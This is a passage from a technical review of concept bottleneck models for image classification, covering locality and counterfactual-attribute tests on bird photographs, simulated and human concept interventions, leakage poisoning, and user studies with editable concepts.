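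*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, by Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, had reported nearly the same result for CEMs, using black masks instead of blurring. A model "respects locality" if its prediction for a concept depends only on the part of the image needed to determine that concept. Covering that part should therefore change the prediction a lot, and covering an unrelated part should change it little. The table gives the average change in prediction on CUB, on a scale from 0 to 1.

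| Model | Relevant part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and probabilistic CBMs (which represent each concept by a distribution over vectors), partly because both did better on other tests. The figures for CUB don't support that recommendation. Both models' predictions changed very little whichever part of the image was covered, including the part relevant to the concept. In one example, covering a bird's tail did not change the predicted tail colour.

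They also explain how a model can predict a concept accurately without looking at it. Suppose there are s clues among the other concepts. Each clue occurs with probability at least β, and when it occurs, it indicates the right value of the missing concept with probability at least 1 − α. A predictor can go through the clues in order and use the first one that occurs. Its error is at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

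where the second term is the chance that no clue occurs. With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the limit is about 8%. The proof treats the clues as independent of one another, which a bird's attributes are not, so the formula can't give an error rate for CUB. It does show why high concept accuracy is possible when concepts predict each other well.

Bottlenecks with machine-made concept labels are no more sensitive to hiding the concept. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) blacked out the region showing each concept in CUB photographs. The concept scores kept 87% of their value in a label-free CBM and 90% in VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector. Jeon and colleagues then trained a model to rely on the patches that CLIP, an image-and-text model, matched to the concept's name. Its concept scores kept 79% of their value, and its species accuracy of 75.2%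 was between those of the other two models.

### A fault that impurity scores miss

Raman and colleagues also checked whether the oracle and niche impurity scores (OIS and NIS) detect a failure of locality. They used simple pictures with two positions, each containing a triangle or a square chosen independently. The concepts record which shape is in each position, so the shape on the right gives no information about the one on the left.

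Networks with three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly. Raman and colleagues then searched for the changes outside a concept's own position that would most alter its prediction. On average, the prediction changed by at least 0.4 in every network and by more than 0.9 with seven layers. Deeper networks were still more vulnerable when the team kept the number of weights or the receptive field constant. Yet the OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and the NIS between 0.41 and 0.47 at every depth, which would normally indicate almost no impurity.

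The scores did not reveal the problem because they compare predictions with labels on ordinary images, where these networks made no mistakes. They can't show what the networks would predict if someone changed the rest of the picture in a way that was absent from the training images.

The fault appears more serious in some tests than in others. Neural networks are often vulnerable to deliberately misleading pixel changes, even if they use sensible evidence on normal images. When the team covered a shape, the seven-layer CBM's prediction changed by 0.50 for that shape's concepts and by only 0.05 for unrelated ones, so by that test it relied mostly on the right part of the image. A CEM was less vulnerable to the misleading pixels, but its predictions changed almost equally under relevant and unrelated masks (0.38 and 0.36).

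### Birds with one attribute replaced

Covering a part removes evidence without adding contrary evidence. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) instead uses generated pictures of familiar birds with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator produced each bird alongside a second one that naturally had the new attribute, and the method kept the two similar during the early steps of generation. After a vision model and people filtered the results, 38,400 pictures of 33 species remained.

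A model that detects attributes in the image should report the new attribute and stop reporting the old one. If the model instead identifies the species and outputs the attributes listed for it, it should miss the new attribute and keep reporting the old one. The last column is the average of the other two. Random guessing or always giving the same answer would score 50%.

| Model and concept labels | New attribute detected | Old attribute no longer reported | Average |
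|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46% |
| Joint CBM, class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44% |
| Independent CBM, instance-level | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53% |
| CEM, class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95% |

The two CBMs with class-level labels had concept accuracies of about 97% on ordinary CUB photographs but did slightly worse than chance on the generated pictures. This is strong evidence that they had learned which attributes go with which species. Some of the errors may have occurred because the generated pictures were unfamiliar, but people had little trouble with them.

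Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model detected the new attribute less than half the time. That figure is misleading on its own, because a model that rarely predicts any attribute will also miss the new one. The CEM's average was clearly better than chance, which seems to conflict with the finding that covering parts of the bird made little difference to a CEM. However, this CEM had a concept accuracy of only 81% on CUB, compared with 95% for the one Saralajew and colleagues tested, so the two may have learned quite different things.

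Vision-language models, which many bottlenecks use to label concepts, made similar mistakes. When six of them were asked to choose among the options for an attribute, the best model picked the new option 46.8% of the time. Each of the six still chose the old option in at least 18% of the pictures.

### Beyond birds

The bypass probes and the receptive-field ablation cover only CUB, where attributes predict one another unusually well. Raman and colleagues also tested COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, using the presence of ten kinds of object as concepts. Covering the relevant object changed an ordinary CBM's prediction by 0.144, compared with 0.095 for an unrelated object, a much wider gap than on CUB. Objects in a scene vary more freely than the colours of a species, so the encoder benefits more from detecting each one directly.

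Machine-labelled bottlenecks did not do consistently better on datasets other than CUB. When Jeon and colleagues removed the relevant region of the image, VLG-CBM's scores kept 99% of their value on animal photographs, 91% on cars and 89% on images of skin disease.

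## Correcting concepts at test time, in simulation and with people

Interventions let a person correct a concept that a bottleneck model has predicted incorrectly, but researchers usually test them without any people. They use the dataset's concept labels in place of an expert who makes no mistakes. For each test image, they replace one predicted concept with its true value, recompute the task prediction, and repeat until every concept is correct. A plot of task accuracy against the number of concepts replaced is called an intervention curve.

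### What true values add

Koh and colleagues ran this test on their X-ray and bird models. For the X-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order chosen using separate validation images. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

The training scheme affected how much corrections helped. The independent bottleneck was slightly less accurate than the sequential and joint ones before corrections, but more accurate once all ten concepts were correct. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, which are what corrections supply. The other two label predictors were trained on predicted scores, which are distributed differently from true values.

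On CUB, each correction covered a group of related attributes, since a person who sees a wing can name its colour instead of answering yes or no for every colour. Koh and colleagues corrected an attribute only if the relevant body part was visible, and they chose the groups in random order. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected. The independent bottleneck again benefited most. This may be partly because the other two bottlenecks pass on logits, which have no fixed value for "present" or "absent". The team therefore used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint bottleneck that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, although it was less accurate without them.

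A model's accuracy before corrections poorly predicted how much corrections would help. On the X-rays, replacing the small non-linear label predictor with a linear one left the initial accuracy about the same but made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

When Zabounidis and colleagues corrected every concept, an ordinary bottleneck's accuracy rose from 75% to 99% on CUB and from 69% to 96% on OAI. Such large gains are likely on these datasets because their concept lists almost determine the labels. Koh and colleagues call their own CUB results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of the same species vary.

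The same procedure lowered accuracy from 47% to 37% when it used the crowd workers' original labels for each CUB photograph, almost the same as the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues obtained from each photograph's true attributes. A correction helps only if the new value is better evidence than the prediction it replaces. The encoder's scores therefore contained more information about the species than the workers' answers did, perhaps partly because training averages out individual workers' mistakes.

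A rising intervention curve also doesn't prove that a model relies on its concepts. On CUB, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model with a plain side channel from 79% to 93%, but the model still had 75% accuracy when given another image's concepts. Two other models, one with a mutual-information penalty and one with whitening, both reached 96% after correction. When given another image's concepts, the whitened model had 60% accuracy and the penalised model only 19%, so the penalised model relied much more on its concepts.

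### Choosing which concept to ask about

Every answer takes someone's time, so Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a rule for choosing the next question. Their method, CooP, gives each unanswered concept a score:

score = α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost

The method queries the concept with the highest score, updates the prediction and rescores the remaining concepts. Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept prediction. Influence is the absolute difference between the current probability of the predicted label and its average probability over the possible answers. The team chose the weights α, β and γ on validation images.

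Averaging before taking the difference can give an important question a low influence score. Suppose the predicted label has a probability of 0.5, which would rise to 0.8 if the concept were present and fall to 0.2 if it were absent. If both answers are equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the influence is zero, although either answer would change the probability a lot. The uncertainty term partly compensates for this. On CUB, uncertainty and influence each did better alone than a fixed order of questions, and combining them did best.

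Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on CUB, OAI and CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with 13 concepts. It beat a fixed order on all three, but the size of the improvement is unclear. Their abstract reports a gain of 5–10% over competitive baselines after five questions, while their results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order. A comparison method that used the true label to choose its questions did noticeably better than CooP, so there is room for improvement.

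For the chest X-rays, medical experts helped set the costs. A concept that anyone could recognise cost 1 unit, a moderately difficult one 3 and a very difficult one 10. Taking costs into account gave better predictions for the same total cost. The task suits this approach because the label is "no finding" and the concepts are mostly the possible findings, so confirming one of them, such as a fracture, settles the label.

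Two of the paper's example photographs point to a problem with the simulated expert. CooP selected questions about the wing shape of birds with closed wings, and about tail colours hidden in shadow. The model is uncertain about these concepts because the image does not show them clearly. The simulated expert's answers can still come from the dataset's list of attributes for the species, but a person looking at the same photograph might not be able to answer. A policy that selects concepts the model is uncertain about may therefore choose questions that people cannot answer.

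### When a correct answer makes the prediction worse

Leakage can make a true concept value less useful than the score it replaces. In the earlier example, a concept had scores of 0.9 and 0.8 when present and 0.2 and 0.1 when absent, and the higher score in each pair meant label 1. A label predictor that has learned this pattern is always right. Replacing each score with the true value, 1 or 0, removes the difference within each pair. If the predictor treats 1 like 0.9 and 0 like 0.1, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every concept was already correct after rounding.

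Koh and colleagues saw a milder version of this on the X-rays. Inserting the true concepts slightly increased the error of a joint bottleneck trained with λ = 0.01, which gave concept errors very little weight. The 67-point gap that Parisini and colleagues found with pictures of shapes is an extreme case.

Some designs keep the leaked information after a correction. In a concept embedding model (CEM), a correction selects one of two vectors that both depend on the image. In a model with a side channel, a correction leaves the side channel unchanged. These models don't lose useful information, but they still depend on it when it becomes unreliable.

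### Leakage poisoning

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random specks to test images and then corrected the concepts. Corrections should be valuable here because an expert can often still recognise the concepts in a noisy image.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, correcting every concept brought an ordinary bottleneck to 89.3% accuracy on both clean and noisy images. A CEM reached 90.6% on clean images but only 75.3% on noisy ones.

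In an ordinary bottleneck, each correction replaces a score with a constant, so the label predictor's input no longer depends on the noise once every concept has been corrected. In a CEM, noise changes the vectors for both "present" and "absent", so the label predictor receives unfamiliar input whichever one the correction selects. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

They propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After someone supplies the true values of some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those values. A model that falls below this standard would be more accurate if it ignored the image and used only the person's answers.

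Their own design, MixCEM, tries to use leaked information only when the image looks familiar. It builds each of a concept's two vectors as

vector = fixed part + (1 − H) · image-dependent part

where H is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives the concept a probability of 0.5. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on noisy images, so the image-dependent part shrinks and a correction works more like the constant in an ordinary bottleneck. Training also removes image-dependent parts at random, and penalises label errors that the model makes with only the fixed parts and the true concepts.

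The largest improvement came on a version of the animal dataset AwA2 with about a tenth of its concepts, where MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images with corrected concepts was up to about 48% higher than a CEM's. On clean images without corrections, MixCEM's accuracy was at most about two percentage points below that of the best concept-based model, usually a CEM. MixCEM met the minimum standard on most tasks, but not on CIFAR-10 and not consistently on CelebA. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that unreliable concept labels caused both failures.

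The method depends on the encoder becoming less certain when an image is unfamiliar. If a misleading background produced a confident concept prediction, the image-dependent part would keep most of its influence. MixCEM did better than other leaky models when the researchers swapped the backgrounds of bird photographs. But a probabilistic CBM, which uses fixed vectors, did better than MixCEM in that test when the concept list was complete and no corrections were made. Corrections also can't help if the noise prevents the expert from recognising the concept.

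### The case for benign leakage

In 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, since a model without leakage loses accuracy when concepts are missing. He expects concepts to usually be missing in practice, because labels are expensive and it is hard to foresee every property a task will need.

He defines the leakage he considers benign by dividing each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into two parts. A correction changes the first part, C̄ᵢ, and leaves the remainder, Rᵢ, alone. R stands for all the remainders together, X for the image, C for the true concepts and Y for the label. The subscript −i means every concept except i. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

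- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The remainders contain all the information that the image adds about the label beyond the true concepts.
- **Localisation:** I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). Given the rest of the representation, the part that a correction changes adds as much information about the label as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Localisation rules out, for example, a side channel that duplicates a concept the label depends on. With such a channel, the part that a correction changes would be redundant, and the label predictor could work without it.

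To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss for label errors that the model makes when every concept has its true value:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept encoder's output after all the corrections. Suppose that corrections change only the concept parts and that the label predictor is flexible enough. The lowest achievable loss is then the uncertainty about the label that remains given the true concepts and the remainders:

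H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

Training cannot change H(Y|C), so minimising the loss maximises I(Y;R|C), which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition.

This proof assumes that corrections are already localised. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training will favour localisation anyway, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions and using a corrected value directly is simpler than storing the same information elsewhere. As evidence, he trained a network with no concept loss but set 22 of its units to true concept values when computing L_int. After training, the units' own outputs predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, and corrections improved the network's accuracy. Part of that AUC may come from recognising species, since units that separate species can also predict class-level attributes.

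The main test is the earlier comparison on CUB with 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units and this extra loss reached 73.3% accuracy, while an independent bottleneck reached 47.6%. The two models had similar concept AUCs and similar top weights. After several corrections, the hybrid was also more accurate than the independent bottleneck was with all 22 concepts correct.

Without the extra loss, several leaky models barely responded to corrections when they had only 22 concepts. They did respond when they had all 112, though less than an independent bottleneck did, so missing concepts were part of the reason for the weak response.

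The loss works best in designs that keep leaked information after a correction. On AwA2 with nine of its 85 concepts, the loss made jointly trained bottlenecks more accurate than independent ones before any corrections, but the jointly trained models' accuracy fell as corrections began. In these models, each correction overwrites a score that may contain leaked information.

### What remains unexplained to the user

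The experiments show that a leaky model can be accurate and respond well to corrections. They are weaker evidence that it is interpretable, because concept AUC measures how well each named score predicts its own concept and leaves out the hybrid's 500 unnamed units.

Similar top weights do not rule out heavy use of the unnamed units either. A unit's contribution to a prediction is its weight times its value. Five named concepts with weights of 2 and values of 1 would contribute 10 in total, while 500 unnamed units with weights of 0.05 and values of 1 would contribute 25. The five largest weights would all belong to named concepts, but most of the score would come from the unnamed units. Randomising the side channel, as Zabounidis and colleagues did with their models, would test its influence more directly.

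The accuracy figures suggest that this influence is large. For at least a quarter of the test photographs, the hybrid predicted the right species and the independent bottleneck did not. In some of these cases, the independent label predictor may have handled concept errors poorly. In many of the others, the hybrid probably used information that a user would not find in the 22 scores.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But an independent bottleneck's prediction follows entirely from its listed scores, even if those scores partly reflect the bird's general appearance. The scores cannot explain why the bird has its true label. The hybrid's scores also leave out part of the reason for the prediction itself, and a user cannot tell whether that part is a real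 feature of the bird or something in the background.

Sufficiency does not distinguish between the two. If each species in the training set appears against its own kind of background, the background is part of the information the image adds about the label, so the remainders should include it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a general problem of neural networks. His definition can therefore count leakage as benign even if it becomes harmful on new images.

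The hybrid is the better choice for someone who mainly wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, but it is less suitable for someone who needs to check what a prediction depends on.

### Experiments with people

Unlike the simulated expert, people can handle only a limited number of concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, put the practical limit at 32 or fewer, based on human studies. The usual CUB bottleneck has 112 concepts. A shorter list is easier to use but more likely to be incomplete, which encourages leakage.

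Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, gave participants only six concepts. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using partly subjective concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow using visible features such as "striped chest". For the sparrows, the team chose photographs that showed all six features and checked the concept labels by hand.

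The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support. Everyone classified ten items without feedback. The model's label was right for eight of them, so a person who always copied it would score 80%.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

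On the emails, all three kinds of AI support were significantly better than none, but on the sparrows, only the two kinds with concepts were. Neither seeing nor editing the concepts gave significantly higher overall accuracy than the label alone in either task. Seeing concepts did help people resist some of the model's mistakes. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw concepts they could not edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

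About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the sparrow task). Excluding them raised accuracy in the sparrow task to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049), but made no such difference in the email task. Bogani and colleagues conclude that a benefit depends on active use of the model, a difficult task and concepts that are easy to identify.

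The 86% figure is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison because it excludes the 30 people who never edited. They may have been less engaged, and similar people remain in the label-only group. The published averages imply that these 30 were right about 77% of the time, close to the label-only group's 79%. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but doubt that it explains the whole effect, because the same exclusion did not improve the result on the emails. However, motivation may matter more in an unfamiliar task, so the email result doesn't rule out that explanation.

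People were more confident in their answers with editable concepts than with no support on the sparrow task, but not on the email task. In both tasks, people who edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to say that the model could outperform a novice. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Experts and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested a bottleneck with 12 people trained or training in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin images, of which the model had classified seven correctly. Seven participants edited concepts, which generally made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. The participants' own diagnoses were right 78.6% of the time if they had edited concepts and 78.0% if they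 had not.

The team also asked 104 people to play Blackjack with a model's advice. Showing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Editing the concepts brought no statistically significant improvement overall. With one version of the less accurate model, players who edited concepts made the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who could have edited but did not. With the accurate model, players who edited did slightly worse, at 83.8% compared with 86.6%. Players chose whether to edit, and these comparisons come from groups of only 13 people.

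People made many edits for reasons other than correcting an error. Furby and colleagues classified 160 of the 243 edits in Blackjack as adjustments, which included trying out intermediate values and changing the same concept more than once. Players also reversed 60 edits. Some people were apparently using the sliders to learn how the model worked, which a simulated test does not cover.

Agreement between people and the model is hard to interpret for a related reason. People agreed with the model on 82% of the skin images they left unedited, although it was right only 70% of the time, which Furby and colleagues see as a sign of over-trust. People agreed with its original diagnosis on 66% of the images they did edit, but they may have edited those images because they already disagreed.

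Bogani and colleagues criticise the small groups and the use of sliders for yes-or-no concepts. They also point out that every dermatology participant could edit concepts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of editing from that of seeing the concepts or the label.

### Simulated and human gains compared

The gains are much larger in simulation than with people. In simulations by Zabounidis and colleagues, correcting every concept removed 96% of the ordinary bottleneck's errors on CUB and 87% on OAI. People made about a fifth fewer errors on the sparrows with editable concepts than with the label alone, and about a tenth fewer on the emails, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison is rough because the simulations count errors in the model's label, while the figures for people count errors in their final answers.

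The way people edited concepts helps explain the gap. The simulated expert corrects every wrong concept and leaves the right ones alone. On the sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. On the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. A person who notices a striped chest can also use it to choose the species without correcting the model first.

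Corrections may be more useful when they give the model information it could not get from its input. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier system that recommended documents from an editable profile of each user. When people edited the concepts in their own profiles, recommendations became 20–47% more accurate.
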